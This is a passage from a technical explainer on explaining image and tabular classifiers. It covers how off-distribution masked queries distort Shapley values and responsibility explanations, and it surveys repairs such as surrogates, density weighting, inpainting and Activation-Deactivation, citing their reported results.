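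The test is strict, since one misplaced feature makes the whole explanation wrong. A random ranking would pass about once in 15,500 times, so interventional values that pass a third of the time still contain a lot of information. Frye and colleagues attribute the errors to uncontrolled model behaviour away from the data, but the forest's flagging of a half-and-half mixture is arguably correct. The attributions can therefore be wrong even when the model's outputs on the splices are sensible, because those outputs are little help in explaining why the real point is an outlier. A neural network may add further errors.

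Frye and colleagues also tested neural networks, though without a known right answer. For the abalone network, they averaged each feature's score for the correct class over the dataset, which gives the feature's share of the network's accuracy. One feature had a large negative share when they used splices, as if the network would do better without it, but every share was positive when they used conditional values. On handwritten digits, their network could make sensible predictions from splices only when nearly all the pixels were original, so the interventional scores came mainly from very large coalitions.

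### Learning the conditional average

The most direct fix is to learn the conditional value function from data. This function averages the network's output over realistic inputs that share the kept values. With a few binary features, we can find real examples that match the kept values and average the network's outputs on them. Continuous features and images have hardly any exact matches, so in 2020 Frye and colleagues proposed two ways to estimate the average without them.

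One is a generative model that draws realistic fillers. They trained a variational autoencoder, which has an encoder that compresses an input to a few hidden numbers *z* and a decoder that reconstructs the input from them. They then trained a second encoder to estimate the same hidden numbers from the kept features alone. Together these give an estimated distribution of complete inputs,

p̂(x′ given x_S) = ∫ p(x′ given z) r(z given x_S) dz

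where *r* is the second encoder and *p* the decoder. We draw several inputs x′, run the classifier on each, and average the outputs.

The other way is a surrogate, a new network *g* that predicts the classifier's output on the full input from the kept features alone. Frye and colleagues marked absent features with −1, a value that never occurs in the data, and trained *g* to minimize

E[(f(x) − g(x_S))²]

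over random inputs and coalitions. The best possible prediction under squared error is the conditional average, so a well-trained surrogate gives v(S) in one query. In their experiments, it needed about a tenth as many model evaluations as the generative method for the same precision. But each classifier needs its own surrogate, while a generative model can serve every classifier trained on the same data.

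Frye and colleagues compared both methods with splicing by measuring the mean squared difference between f(x) and the estimated v(S) on test data. A lower value means a better estimate of the conditional average:

| Data | Splicing | Generative model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
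| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

The error cannot reach 0, because the kept features do not fully determine the output. The drug data has ten two-valued features, so Frye and colleagues could use exact matches to calculate the lowest possible error, 0.0436. The generative model removed about half of the avoidable error, and the surrogate removed nearly all of it. The surrogate therefore approximates the conditional average well, which is what they trained it to do. That average may not be the right thing to explain, since attributions based on it can credit features that the classifier never uses.

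Both methods add a second model, whose errors affect the scores. Yeh and colleagues object that the generative model redraws the whole input, so the kept features may not stay at their original values. They also prove that a surrogate that fits its training set perfectly averages the network's outputs on the training examples that exactly match the kept values. With continuous data, the only match is usually the input itself, so every non-empty coalition has the value f(x) and all the features get equal scores, whatever the network computes. Frye and colleagues measured their errors on test data, where a surrogate that had memorized its training set should do badly, so their surrogates probably didn't come close to this extreme. The proof is still a good reason to check any surrogate on new data.

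Conditional Shapley values still depend partly on rare inputs. If the kept values form a rare combination, the average covers inputs that were scarce in the network's training data. Yeh and colleagues find that changing the model in regions with little data can therefore still alter conditional Shapley values.

*FW-Shapley* (2025), a method for estimating Shapley values quickly, and *InstaSHAP* (2025) still train surrogates on masked inputs. *FW-Shapley* notes that the best possible surrogate does not depend on how often each coalition appears in training, so it samples coalitions uniformly. For tabular data, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes surrogates that receive zeros for absent features and an indicator for each feature to distinguish masked values from real zeros. Training a separate regression for each coalition is more flexible,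 but it becomes computationally demanding as the number of features grows.

Researchers have had little way to tell how uncertain a conditional Shapley estimate is. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), nearly all existing work produces point estimates, and two current software packages offer no confidence intervals with established coverage. The paper develops such intervals for a measure of a feature's importance across a whole dataset, but they don't apply to the scores for one photograph.

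### Weighting splices by density

In 2022, Yeh and colleagues proposed keeping the splices but giving unrealistic ones little weight. Their joint-baseline value function is

v(S) = f(x_S, b_R) × p(x_S, b_R)

where b is a fixed baseline, R is the set of absent features and *p* is the density of the data, which is high for common inputs and close to 0 for impossible ones. In the example of job and savings, the customers with only one of the two have a density of 0. Their outputs *a* and *b* then have no effect, and each feature scores 1/4 in all five networks.

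Yeh and colleagues estimate the density by training a classifier to distinguish real inputs from splices. If the classifier gives an input a probability *c* of being real, the estimated density is proportional to c/(1 − c). An input with *c* = 0.9 gets 81 times the weight of one with *c* = 0.1. Training this classifier on a subset of ImageNet with 50 classes took 74 seconds, compared with 2,976 seconds for a surrogate. Computing the scores for one image took about half an hour with any of the methods.

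They tested the scores with deletion curves on 50 images, using a ResNet-18 network, and measured the area under each curve, where lower is better:

| What the curve tracks | Baseline Shapley | Joint-baseline | Conditional, with a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network output | 0.504 | 0.549 | 0.556 |
| Output × density | 0.270 | 0.207 | 0.348 |

The joint-baseline scores did best only on output times density, the quantity they were designed to explain. On the network's output alone, baseline Shapley values did better than both repairs. This is only weak evidence against the repairs, because a deletion test also runs the network on masked images and so may favour scores that depend on its response to them. In another test, Yeh and colleagues removed random sets of pixels and compared the drop in output with the sum of the removed pixels' scores. The rank correlation was 0.18 for joint-baseline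 scores, 0.13 for baseline scores and 0.12 for conditional scores. They used only ten orderings per image, so sampling error may explain part of why these correlations are low.

The main drawback of the joint-baseline method is that it explains the network's output multiplied by the data density, rather than the network alone. Taufiq and colleagues demonstrate this with two independent standard normal features and the model f(x) = exp(x1²/2), which ignores x2. The density is proportional to exp(−(x1² + x2²)/2), so multiplying it by f cancels x1 and leaves exp(−x2²/2). The method therefore gives x1, the only feature the model uses, a score of 0 and attributes everything to x2.

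The scores also no longer add up to the change in the output. In the job and savings example, the output rises by 1 but the scores add up to 1/2, because half of the customers have both features.

### Discarding unrealistic splices

Taufiq and colleagues proposed a different compromise in 2023. They draw fillers without regard to the kept values, as in the interventional version, but discard splices that fall outside a chosen region of realistic inputs:

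v(S) = E[f(x_S, Z_R) g(x_S, Z_R)] / E[g(x_S, Z_R)]

Here Z is a random example from the data, and g is 1 for an input inside the region and 0 for one outside it. Dividing by the average of g gives an average over only the splices inside the region. In practice, g is a classifier trained to recognize realistic inputs, for instance by distinguishing real examples from randomly altered ones. It needs training only once, and each splice needs one query to the network and one to the classifier.

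The method guarantees that if two models differ by at most δ inside the region, no value v(S) differs by more than δ, whatever the models do elsewhere. A smaller region requires the models to agree on fewer inputs, but it can give credit to a feature the model does not use. Suppose half of the bank's customers have a job, half have savings, and 1 per cent have only one of the two. The bank approves anyone with a job, and the applicant has both. If the region includes the rare customers, job gets 1/2 and savings gets 0, exactly as in the interventional version. If it excludes them, each feature gets 1/4, so the choice of region determines whether savings appear to matter.

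Taufiq and colleagues tested the method on two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model whose output equals the first feature. They then altered the model by adding five times the second feature to its output, but only outside a region that holds 99.9 per cent of the data. Both models had a test error of 0. They computed scores for 500 points and counted how often the second feature ranked first. With interventional values, this never happened on the original model, but it happened for more than half of the points on the altered model. The restricted version reduced that share to about 10 per cent.

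The restricted version also ranked the second feature first for 4 per cent of the points on the original model, because it ignores some splices. Conditional values did so for more than 30 per cent, and joint-baseline values averaged over many baselines did so for about 20 per cent. These comparisons treat interventional values on the original model as correct, so they favour a method designed to stay close to those values.

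Taufiq and colleagues describe experiments on synthetic data and tables, but photographs are a harder case. Two photographs spliced along superpixel boundaries rarely look like a single photograph, so a strict classifier would reject nearly all of the splices. The average would then depend on the few that passed, making the estimate very noisy. A more lenient classifier would accept unrealistic splices.

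### Networks trained on masked inputs

Another repair changes the network instead of the value function. If training includes randomly masked inputs, so that it minimizes

E[loss(f(x_S, mask), y)]

over examples and coalitions, where *y* is the correct class, then masked inputs are no longer off-distribution. A network that learned this perfectly would output the probability of each class given the visible features. Baseline Shapley values could then use those outputs directly.

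These values come close to conditional ones. Frye and colleagues show that if a model predicts the true class probabilities, its conditional value function also equals the probability of the class given the kept features. They checked this on the drug data by training 1,024 random forests, one for each coalition of the ten features. Scores based on the accuracy of these forests agreed with the conditional scores of a single forest trained on all ten features.

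As with ROAR, the retrained network may use different evidence, so its scores explain the original decision only if the owner has deployed the retrained version. Retraining also requires access to the network. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) avoids the first problem by training networks that produce Shapley values as part of each prediction. It tests them on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 by keeping or removing the top half of the features and measuring accuracy. This test shows whether the top features help the network classify, but not whether each score is correct.

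In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) studied a vision transformer that detects tumours in brain scans. Blacking out irrelevant patches pushed its predictions towards "healthy", even when the tumour was still visible. They measured this bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how often the network predicted each class on masked and on complete images, which is 0 when the frequencies match. After they fine-tuned the network on images with about half the patches blacked out, the bias was 0.0007 on brain scans, 0.027 on chest X-rays and 0.022 on images of breast tissue.

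Sridhar and colleagues also propose MCal, a correction that needs less computation. It leaves the network unchanged and adjusts its raw class scores *z* to W*z* + b. They choose the matrix W and the vector b so that the adjusted scores for a masked image predict the class the network gave the complete image. Each training run took 5 seconds or less. MCal often reduced the bias more than fine-tuning did when it used a separate correction for each share of masked patches, but it usually did worse with a single correction for all shares.

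Individual outputs can still be wrong when the bias is lower. If masking flipped every output between "tumour" and "healthy", and the two classes were equally common, the measured bias would be 0. MCal uses only the class scores, so it cannot recover evidence that the network failed to extract from a masked image.

On the brain scans, SHAP explanations of the corrected network did better on a sufficiency test, which measures how much the network's confidence falls when only the top-ranked patches remain visible (a smaller drop is better). But the correction trains the network to keep its original prediction on masked images, so its confidence would probably fall less under any ranking. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that SHAP now identifies the right patches.

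Built-in support for missing inputs helped the vision transformer that Jain and colleagues tested, but it doesn't always help. Sridhar and colleagues found that using it made XGBoost, a decision-tree program, more biased on two of their three medical tables.

### Realistic fillers for photographs

For photographs, the closest current equivalent of conditional fillers is inpainting. A generative network replaces the masked region with something that fits the rest of the picture. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) added the inpainting network LaMa to LIME, which fits a linear formula to a classifier's outputs on masked images, much as KernelSHAP does. They explained the decisions of InceptionV3, a convolutional network, on ImageNet photographs.

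They first used the Fréchet inception distance to measure how realistic the altered images were. It compares the network's internal features on real and altered images, and a lower score means the two are more alike. Filling each superpixel with its average colour gave 30.5, and inpainting with LaMa gave 6.7. DeepFill, an older inpainting network, gave 56.5, so inpainted images can be further from the real data than images with flat patches of colour.

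Lindl and colleagues then tested the explanations on 100 images. They cropped each photograph to the smallest rectangle around its highest-scoring region, enlarged the crop, and calculated a score from its size and the probability the network gave it. Unlike deletion, this test does not mask any pixels. Lower scores are better, and the average was −1.82 with LaMa at its best setting and −1.63 with average colours. The difference is equivalent to making the crop about 17 per cent smaller at the same probability. LaMa did better at all four settings they tried, but the gain was small compared with the variation between images.

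The explanations were slightly less stable with LaMa. When Lindl and colleagues repeated each explanation ten times with new random masks, the agreement between the rankings of the top ten superpixels was 0.85 with LaMa and 0.89 with average colours, where 1 is perfect agreement. LaMa also nearly tripled the time per explanation, from about 4.4 to 12 seconds. They did not test Shapley values, which give more weight to heavily masked images than LIME does. LaMa would have to fill in more of those images, so its fillers might be less reliable there.

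Inpainting can also undo the masking. In one photograph, Lindl and colleagues masked three rose hips, but the superpixel boundary left slivers of red visible, and LaMa used them to paint the rose hips back in. The classifier's confidence stayed high, so the rose hips seemed unimportant. Extending the mask by 8 pixels solved the problem, and the confidence dropped sharply.

Under the conditional definition, the restored rose hips are a reasonable filler, although Lindl and colleagues treat them as a failure. If the slivers show that the picture contains rose hips, most realistic completions will include them. The conditional Shapley value then divides the credit between the rose hips and the slivers, while a user probably wants to know what happens when the rose hips are gone. More realistic fillers do not resolve this conflict, and a better inpainting network may reconstruct hidden objects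 more often.

LaMa also produces only one filler for each mask, whereas conditional Shapley values require an average over many. Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, can produce several but take much longer. *Auditing Sybil* (2026) uses one to explain a network that predicts lung cancer risk. The paper describes its attributions, which also score pairs of features, as interventional, but its diffusion model starts from the visible part of the scan, so the fillers should depend on that part, as in the conditional version. The scores then depend on how well the diffusion model has learned what lungs look like. Sarpong and Commey point out that anyone who repairs off-distribution queries with an additional model has to verify that model too.

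## What off-distribution queries do to responsibility explanations

A Shapley value averages over every coalition, so one misleading query can shift it only a little. Responsibility depends on the smallest set of features that restores or undoes the decision, and one query can be enough to show that such a set exists. Many off-distribution errors therefore have no effect on responsibility, but others can move a score from 0 to 1.

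### One wrong answer among sixteen

Suppose we divide a photograph into quadrants, and only quadrant 1 contains any evidence of a ladybug. A dependable network would return "ladybug" for the eight coalitions that include quadrant 1 and for none of the other eight. Now suppose the network gives one wrong answer, returning "ladybug" when only quadrant 4 is visible. It may have learned to associate black shapes next to green leaves with ladybugs, and the masked quadrants are black.

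Quadrant 4 is now a minimal sufficient set by itself, so its sufficient responsibility rises from 0 to 1, the same as quadrant 1's. Its counterfactual responsibility stays at 0, because masking quadrant 1 alone still undoes the decision and masking the other quadrants never does.

The opposite error is a lost class. Suppose the network answers correctly when only quadrant 4 is visible, but fails to return "ladybug" when we mask only quadrant 4. Its counterfactual responsibility then rises to 1, because masking it undoes the decision, while its sufficient responsibility stays at 0. The scores for quadrants 1 to 4, in order, are:

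| Score | No wrong answer | False "ladybug" with only quadrant 4 visible | Lost "ladybug" with only quadrant 4 masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient responsibility | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Counterfactual responsibility | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Shapley value | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 11/12, −1/12, −1/12, 1/4 | 11/12, −1/12, −1/12, 1/4 |

The Shapley values are the same for both errors. In the first case, quadrant 4 wrongly gets a credit of 1 when it comes first, which happens in a quarter of the orderings. The quadrant that follows it loses 1, which happens to each of the other three in a twelfth of all orderings. In the second case, quadrant 4 wrongly gets the credit when it comes last, and the quadrant just before it loses 1.

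The network can misclassify 14 coalitions, not counting the complete image and the fully masked one. An error on any of them changes the Shapley values, but only eight affect sufficient responsibility, and only eight affect counterfactual responsibility. For example, if the network stops predicting the class when quadrants 1 and 2 are visible, sufficient responsibility doesn't change, because quadrant 1 is still sufficient alone.

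The gap between the scores widens with more features. With 20 superpixels, if the classifier wrongly outputs "ladybug" when only one superpixel is visible, that superpixel's Shapley value rises by 1/20, but its sufficient responsibility still goes from 0 to 1.

Searching for a minimum also tends to pick out errors. Suppose only one of the 20 superpixels carries evidence, and the network wrongly returns the class for a random 1 per cent of the coalitions without it. The 19 irrelevant superpixels form 171 pairs, so we should expect one or two to pass by accident. About one in six irrelevant superpixels would have a sufficient responsibility of at least 1/2, while their Shapley values would typically change by less than 0.01.

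ReX is less prone to false passes of this kind than an exhaustive search. It tests only four rectangles at a time and combines 20 random partitions, so a false pass that depends on the exact position of the cuts is unlikely to recur. But ReX continues with the passing coalition that has the smallest area, which favours the most heavily masked images. If the network responds to the masking colour, the same error can recur in every partition.

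Requiring a set to pass both tests gives some protection. The set must restore the class when everything else is masked, and masking the set must change the class of the original image. In both examples above, quadrant 1 passes both tests and quadrant 4 passes only one, so it would take two wrong answers to make quadrant 4 an explanation. However, the set must be larger wherever the evidence is redundant, as it is in the peacock photograph. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) uses explanations that pass both tests as well as ordinary sufficient sets.

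### When the masking value moves the explanation

A masking colour can itself be evidence for a class. In *POMELO*, Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2026) studied a network that sorts celebrity portraits by hair colour. When they blacked out random segments, the network's answers shifted towards "black hair". For a black-haired person, a search with black masking could then find very small sufficient sets that preserve the network's answer mainly because of the mask.

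Changing the masking value can move an explanation off the object. *Activation-Deactivation* (Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) describes a search for small sufficient sets in a photograph of an ibex, a wild goat, using four masking values: minimum, maximum, average and zero. The network, EfficientNet-V2, labelled all four resulting fragments "ibex", although none contained any part of the animal. The same happened with a photograph of a platypus.

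Such a result has two possible explanations. The network may have learned that ibexes live among rocks and now recognizes the rocks, in which case the fragment reveals a real fault. Or the fragment and its mask may together form a strange image that the network happens to classify as "ibex". The passing query does not show which explanation is correct. Chanchal and colleagues prefer explanations that include the animal because these match human intuition, but they also write that a sufficient set need not make sense to a person.

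To measure how much the masking value matters in general, they compared the sets from different masking values using the Dice score, which is twice the area two sets share divided by the sum of their areas. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets that don't overlap. For two sets of the same size, a score of 0.5 means that half of each set is missing from the other. They tested three networks on three collections of photographs, and for ReX the average score between two masking values ranged from 0.31 to 0.65.

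Some of this disagreement probably comes from ReX's random starting partitions rather than from masking. Many photographs have several sufficient sets, so two runs with the same masking value would also differ. The comparison doesn't include such repeated runs, so it can't show how much of the disagreement the masking value causes.

### Switching off activations instead of masking pixels

Chanchal and colleagues propose hiding pixels inside the network, so that no masking values are needed. Their general method is Activation-Deactivation, and ConvAD is the version for convolutional networks. An activation is a number that the network computes at a position in one of its layers. ConvAD sets the activations that belong to hidden pixels to 0, and does so again at each later stage where they could influence the result.

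The program has to track which activations belong to hidden pixels, so it passes the mask through the network alongside the image. For each position, it calculates what share of the filter's inputs is visible and keeps the activation only if this share exceeds a threshold τ.

In a row of eight pixels with only the first four visible, a filter three pixels wide covers pixels 3 to 5 at position 4, so two thirds of its inputs are visible. The share is one third at position 5 and 0 at position 6. With τ = 0, ConvAD keeps positions 4 and 5 and sets position 6 to 0. In the next layer, position 6 receives an input from position 5, so it becomes active.

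This example also shows the leakage that Chanchal and colleagues list as a limitation. At position 5, the filter's output mixes visible and hidden pixels, and no threshold can separate them. A higher threshold would discard the mixture but also lose some visible information. The problem is worse with scattered masks than with compact ones, because scattered masks make most filters cover both visible and hidden pixels.

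Chanchal and colleagues used τ = 0 throughout, which by their own formula is ConvAD's most lenient setting because it keeps every activation with at least one visible input. They describe it as the "strictest setting", one that puts the method at a disadvantage. Their results may therefore include more leakage than this description suggests.

When nothing is hidden, the modified network provably gives exactly the same output as the original, so ConvAD starts from the right decision without retraining. The proof doesn't extend to the partly hidden images from which ReX computes responsibility, and the two networks can disagree on those. Zero activations are still values, and training may not have exposed later layers to whole regions of them. This may be less of a problem because convolutional networks usually pad the edges of an image with zeros, so their filters have been trained on some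 areas with no signal.

LayerMask (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2023) also acts inside the network. It limits the influence of masked regions layer by layer, using max-pooling and padding based on neighbouring values. Unlike ConvAD, it doesn't guarantee that the modified network agrees with the original when the whole image is visible.

### The Activation-Deactivation experiments

Chanchal and colleagues used three convolutional networks, ResNet-50, RegNetY-12GF and EfficientNet-V2. They chose 150 photographs at random from each of ImageNet, a newer ImageNet test set and PASCAL-VOC. They ranked the pixels with ReX, LIME and Grad-CAM, and used ReX's final step to extract a sufficient set from each ranking. They repeated this with confidence requirements ranging from none to 90 per cent of the network's confidence in the complete photograph.

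Chanchal and colleagues mainly measured robustness, by pasting each explanation onto 100 other backgrounds and counting how often the network still returned the original class. On plain coloured backgrounds, ConvAD's explanations were usually more robust than those from any masking value, with a reported average advantage of 30 to 40 per cent. No masking value was best everywhere. For RegNetY, a masking value of zero did best on PASCAL-VOC but not on the two ImageNet collections.

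At the strictest confidence requirement, ConvAD's fragments had to give at least 90 per cent of the original confidence in isolation. When pasted onto natural backgrounds, which were photographs of other classes, these fragments succeeded only about 20 per cent of the time. Chanchal and colleagues point out that a plain background gives every class a similar, low probability, so even weak evidence can decide the result. A photograph of a bus already contains strong evidence for "bus", which the pasted fragment has to outweigh. A low robustness score therefore does not prove that a fragment is irrelevant, but it does show how much a claim of sufficiency depends on the fragment's surroundings.

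ConvAD did up to 22 per cent better than its rivals on transfer, which is whether an explanation found for one network also works for another. High transfer suggests that the fragment contains features that several networks use, though networks trained on the same photographs may share shortcuts.

Size complicates both results, because a larger fragment should survive on more backgrounds and convince more networks whatever method found it. ConvAD's explanations are larger than those from masking. These are the average sizes with ReX on ImageNet, first with no confidence requirement and then with the 90 per cent one:

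| Way of hiding pixels | ResNet-50 | RegNetY-12GF | EfficientNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2.9%, 11.0% | 1.8%, 6.3% | 9.3%, 17.4% |
| Average | 3.5%, 13.0% | 2.2%, 6.7% | 9.3%, 17.4% |
| Minimum | 5.8%, 20.3% | 3.7%, 10.2% | 9.7%, 18.3% |
| Maximum | 7.0%, 21.8% | 3.3%, 9.7% | 10.3%, 18.5% |
| LayerMask | 5.3%, 7.7% | 6.8%, 15.1% | 11.9%, 19.2% |
| ConvAD | 7.1%, 23.8% | 7.7%, 15.9% | 16.3%, 26.7% |

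On PASCAL-VOC with RegNetY, ConvAD's explanations cover 12.7 per cent of the image, about ten times the 1.0 to 1.3 per cent covered by those from the masking values. Chanchal and colleagues dismiss the high transfer scores of a simplified version of LayerMask because its explanations are so large, often covering two thirds of the image. The same objection applies to ConvAD, though less strongly.

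However, size cannot explain all of the difference in robustness. With RegNetY on ImageNet, LayerMask's explanations are almost as large as ConvAD's, yet Chanchal and colleagues report a large gap in robustness between the two methods. To control for size, they could add the next-ranked pixels to the masking-based explanations until these are as large as ConvAD's, and then repeat the robustness test.

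For RegNetY on ImageNet, ConvAD's explanations are larger than those made with masking values and often select different parts of the image. They cover about 11 per cent of the image on average over all the confidence requirements, compared with about 5 per cent for the masking values. If the larger explanations contained the smaller ones, the Dice score would be about 0.6. The measured score is 0.23. This is evidence that the way of hiding pixels matters, but it doesn't establish which part of the original photograph the network used.

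Chanchal and colleagues also tested for redundancy by deleting random pixels from each explanation, favouring those with low scores, until the classifier changed its class or its confidence fell below the required level. ConvAD did about as well as the best alternatives, which suggests that redundant pixels alone don't explain why its sets are large. Because the deletions are random, though, the test could miss a much smaller sufficient set inside the explanation.

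ConvAD requires access to the network's internals, so computing responsibility with it gives up the advantage of being black-box. The current version also works only for convolutional networks. For a vision transformer, it is simpler to hide part of an image by leaving out patches, as Jain and colleagues did with the flatworm.

### Filling the gaps with generated content

Filling removed image regions with generated content avoids plain masks and does not require access to the classifier's internals. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) examined whether explanations improve when the filling comes from a generative network instead of being grey, noise or blur. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) lists later uses in medicine, including studies that remove tumours from scans or replace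 lesions with realistic healthy tissue.

Filling hidden regions with a generator suits counterfactual responsibility better than sufficient responsibility. When we test whether a decision depends on a small lesion, the generator has to fill only a small gap, and it can use the rest of the scan as a guide. To confirm a typical ReX explanation for a convolutional network, it would have to generate about 95 per cent of the image from the remaining 5 per cent. If the visible part were an ibex's horn, the generator might well fill in the rest of the ibex. The network would then return "ibex", and the horn would pass as a sufficient explanation even if the network could not recognize an ibex from a horn alone.

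*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) gives some idea of how much of an image a generator can safely replace. It tests explanations by having Stable Diffusion, an image generator, repaint the highest-ranked patches to try to switch the classifier to its second-choice class. It repaints at most half of the image, because beyond that the generator often produces the second-choice class by adding another object.

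If the generator fills the same gap differently each time, one query may also not be enough to test a set, because the set may pass on one attempt and fail on the next. Even a generator without randomness can fill a superpixel differently depending on which others are masked. Lindl and colleagues suggest this is one reason inpainting made LIME's explanations less stable. With DeepFill, the agreement between repeated rankings was 0.72, lower than with LaMa or flat colours.

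Ademi and colleagues' method, Pomelo, generates variations of the whole image instead of dividing it into masked and unmasked regions, then measures how much each segment has changed. One version uses a normalizing flow, which converts a photograph into a list of numbers and back without loss. Pomelo mixes these numbers with random ones and converts the result into a new face. Another version uses a diffusion model to add noise to the photograph and then remove it with a little randomness. As in LIME, a linear formula then relates the changes in the segments to the classifier's output.

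Ademi and colleagues measured how far the altered portraits were from the training data, using the internal features of a network trained on the same collection of faces. Lower numbers mean more typical images:

| Images | Distance score |
|---|---|
| Faces from the normalizing flow | 398 |
| Real, unaltered faces | 413 |
| Faces from the diffusion model | 415 |
| Inpainted segments | 418 |
| Segments filled with their mean colour | 423 |
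| Blurred segments | 496 |
| Grey segments | 611 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs of other subjects | 640 |
| Black segments | 717 |
| Random noise | 1,388 |

By this measure, a partly blacked-out face is less like the training data than a photograph with no face. Filling each segment with its mean colour did nearly as well as the generators, although Lindl and colleagues found a large gap between mean colours and LaMa on ImageNet. The portraits here were only 64 by 64 pixels and very similar to one another, so the ranking may not hold for ordinary photographs.

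Pomelo's explanations overlapped better with hand-drawn outlines of the hair than ordinary LIME's did. On deletion and insertion tests, however, each method tended to do best when the test used the same kind of filler as the method. Ademi and colleagues therefore draw no firm conclusions from these tests. They also note that Pomelo needs a generator trained on the classifier's training data or similar data, and that it explains "the model and the underlying data distribution together".

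Pomelo can't be used to compute responsibility as it stands, because it changes every segment to some degree. No set of features keeps its original values, so there is no coalition to test for either kind of responsibility. Pomelo's inpainting version leaves some segments unchanged, so ReX could use it, but it would have the same difficulty with large gaps.

Kelly and colleagues object to generators on more general grounds, because using a generator means explaining one opaque model with another. If a generated image changes the classifier's label, the cause may be the classifier's decision rule, what the generator learned about realistic images, or flaws in the generated image. Their alternative is meant for medical scans that a classifier has labelled healthy. They first run ReX on scans labelled diseased and store the explanations. For each scan labelled healthy, their program finds the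 most similar diseased one and takes the pixel values in its explanation. It then gradually shifts the pixel values in a small region of the healthy scan towards these until the classifier's label changes.

Kelly and colleagues tried altering 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin, and report that the altered images stayed closer to the originals than those from generative methods. Every new pixel value comes from a real image, but the values are taken from explanations that ReX found by masking with a fixed value, so off-distribution queries still influence the result. The altered scan also may not resemble any real disease. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to audit the classifier for faults, such as a "tumour" classification produced by a small, unnatural change.

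### Explanations that hold in more than one context

A sufficient set that passes one query may fail on the next background, so a natural remedy is to require it to pass on many. Halpern's general definition of an explanation already allows for this, and Chockler and Halpern apply it to images. In their model, a context determines the value of every pixel, so each context corresponds to an image. Assuming causally independent pixels, a set of pixel values X = x is an explanation of a class relative to a set of contexts K if it meets these conditions:

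- Giving the pixels in X the values x produces the class in every context in K.
- No smaller part of X does the same.
- At least one context in K already has both these pixel values and the class.

K determines how demanding the definition is. If K contains every possible image, the explanation has to work on any background. According to Chockler and Halpern, the explanations that existing tools extract from their pixel rankings match the definition when K consists of the original image and all partial coverings of it. ReX doesn't check all of these coverings. Its last query confirms that the explanation works when all the other pixels are masked, but not when some of them are visible.

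Checking every covering would have caught the first error in the four-quadrant example. Quadrant 4 passes alone but fails when quadrant 2 or 3 is also visible and quadrant 1 is covered, so it is not an explanation relative to all coverings. Quadrant 1 passes in all eight cases and is the only explanation that does.

The second error now causes trouble instead. The network stops predicting the class when we mask only quadrant 4, so quadrant 1 fails in one of its eight cases, and the smallest explanation becomes quadrants 1 and 4. Requiring success in every case protects against false passes but makes the definition sensitive to false failures. With 20 superpixels, a single-superpixel explanation would have to pass 524,288 queries, and one failure would rule it out.

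Chockler and Halpern also define a looser version, the partial explanation, whose goodness is a pair (α, β). The number β is the minimum probability that setting the pixels in X to the values x produces the class in a context drawn from K. The number α is the minimum probability, among contexts that already have both those pixel values and the class, that at least one pixel in X is part of an actual cause.

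If all the coverings are equally likely, quadrant 1 produces the class with a probability of 7/8 after the second error, and quadrant 4 does so with a probability of 5/8 after the first. A required β of 0.8 would accept quadrant 1 and reject quadrant 4, so one wrong answer would no longer determine the result. Quadrant 4 contains no evidence, but its probability is still high because quadrant 1 is visible in half of the coverings and produces the class on its own.

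This problem is worse when one class is much more common than the others. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a brain scan labelled "no tumour". In a general population, nearly every scan gets that label, so fixing the value of a single pixel leads to "no tumour" with very high probability, although the pixel explains nothing. They recommend using scans from patients with suspected tumours and requiring α and β to be very close to 1. An explanation would then have to include pixels from all the likely tumour sites.

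The robustness measure in the Activation-Deactivation study is an adaptation of β, with 100 backgrounds as the set of contexts. ConvAD's strictest explanations therefore have a β of about 0.2 relative to photographs of other classes. Chockler and Halpern's example of a cat's head suggests why we should expect low values for small fragments: pasting a small picture of the head onto other images will change few of their labels to "cat", and pasting a larger one will change more. Requiring a high β on natural backgrounds would therefore produce much larger explanations than ReX normally returns.

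Testing every coalition in the search on 100 backgrounds would raise ReX's tutorial run from 1,106 queries to about 110,000. Testing only the finished explanation on 100 backgrounds takes 100 queries, which is enough to estimate a β of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.04.

Using only real photographs as contexts doesn't keep the queries on-distribution. Pasting a fragment of an ibex onto a street scene creates a composite image, and training constrains the network's output on that image no more than on a masked one. Using many backgrounds makes the result depend less on any one strange image, but it wouldn't remove the effect of a response that the fragment's cut edges trigger every time.

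## Whether off-distribution queries can explain a real decision

Surrogates, inpainting and density weights are all meant to keep queries close to real data. Some researchers think this is a mistake, because an explanation of a network should describe how it responds to its inputs, including those nobody would submit. Others think that a network's response to an impossible customer does little to explain its decision about a real one.

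### The case for changing inputs freely

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, gave a causal argument for interventional Shapley values. They distinguish the true features of an object from the numbers that a program receives as input. Normally these are equal, since a loan form records the customer's real income. But an analyst can type a different income into the form while the customer's real income, job and savings stay as they are. The numbers on the form cause the program's output, so to measure their effects we should set some of them and leave the others undisturbed. In symbols,

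E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

where Y is the output, "do" marks an intervention, S is the coalition and R is the set of remaining features. The right-hand side is the interventional value function.

The conditional version treats the kept values as evidence about the others, so part of the credit it gives to a customer's job is due to her savings. Janzing and colleagues concluded that Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP wrongly but computed the right thing, and that researchers trying to estimate the conditional average more accurately were making SHAP worse. Their argument doesn't require knowing whether jobs lead to savings, because the analyst edits only the form. However, two of those colleagues, Minorics and Blöbaum, later worked with Taufiq on the method that discards unrealistic splices.

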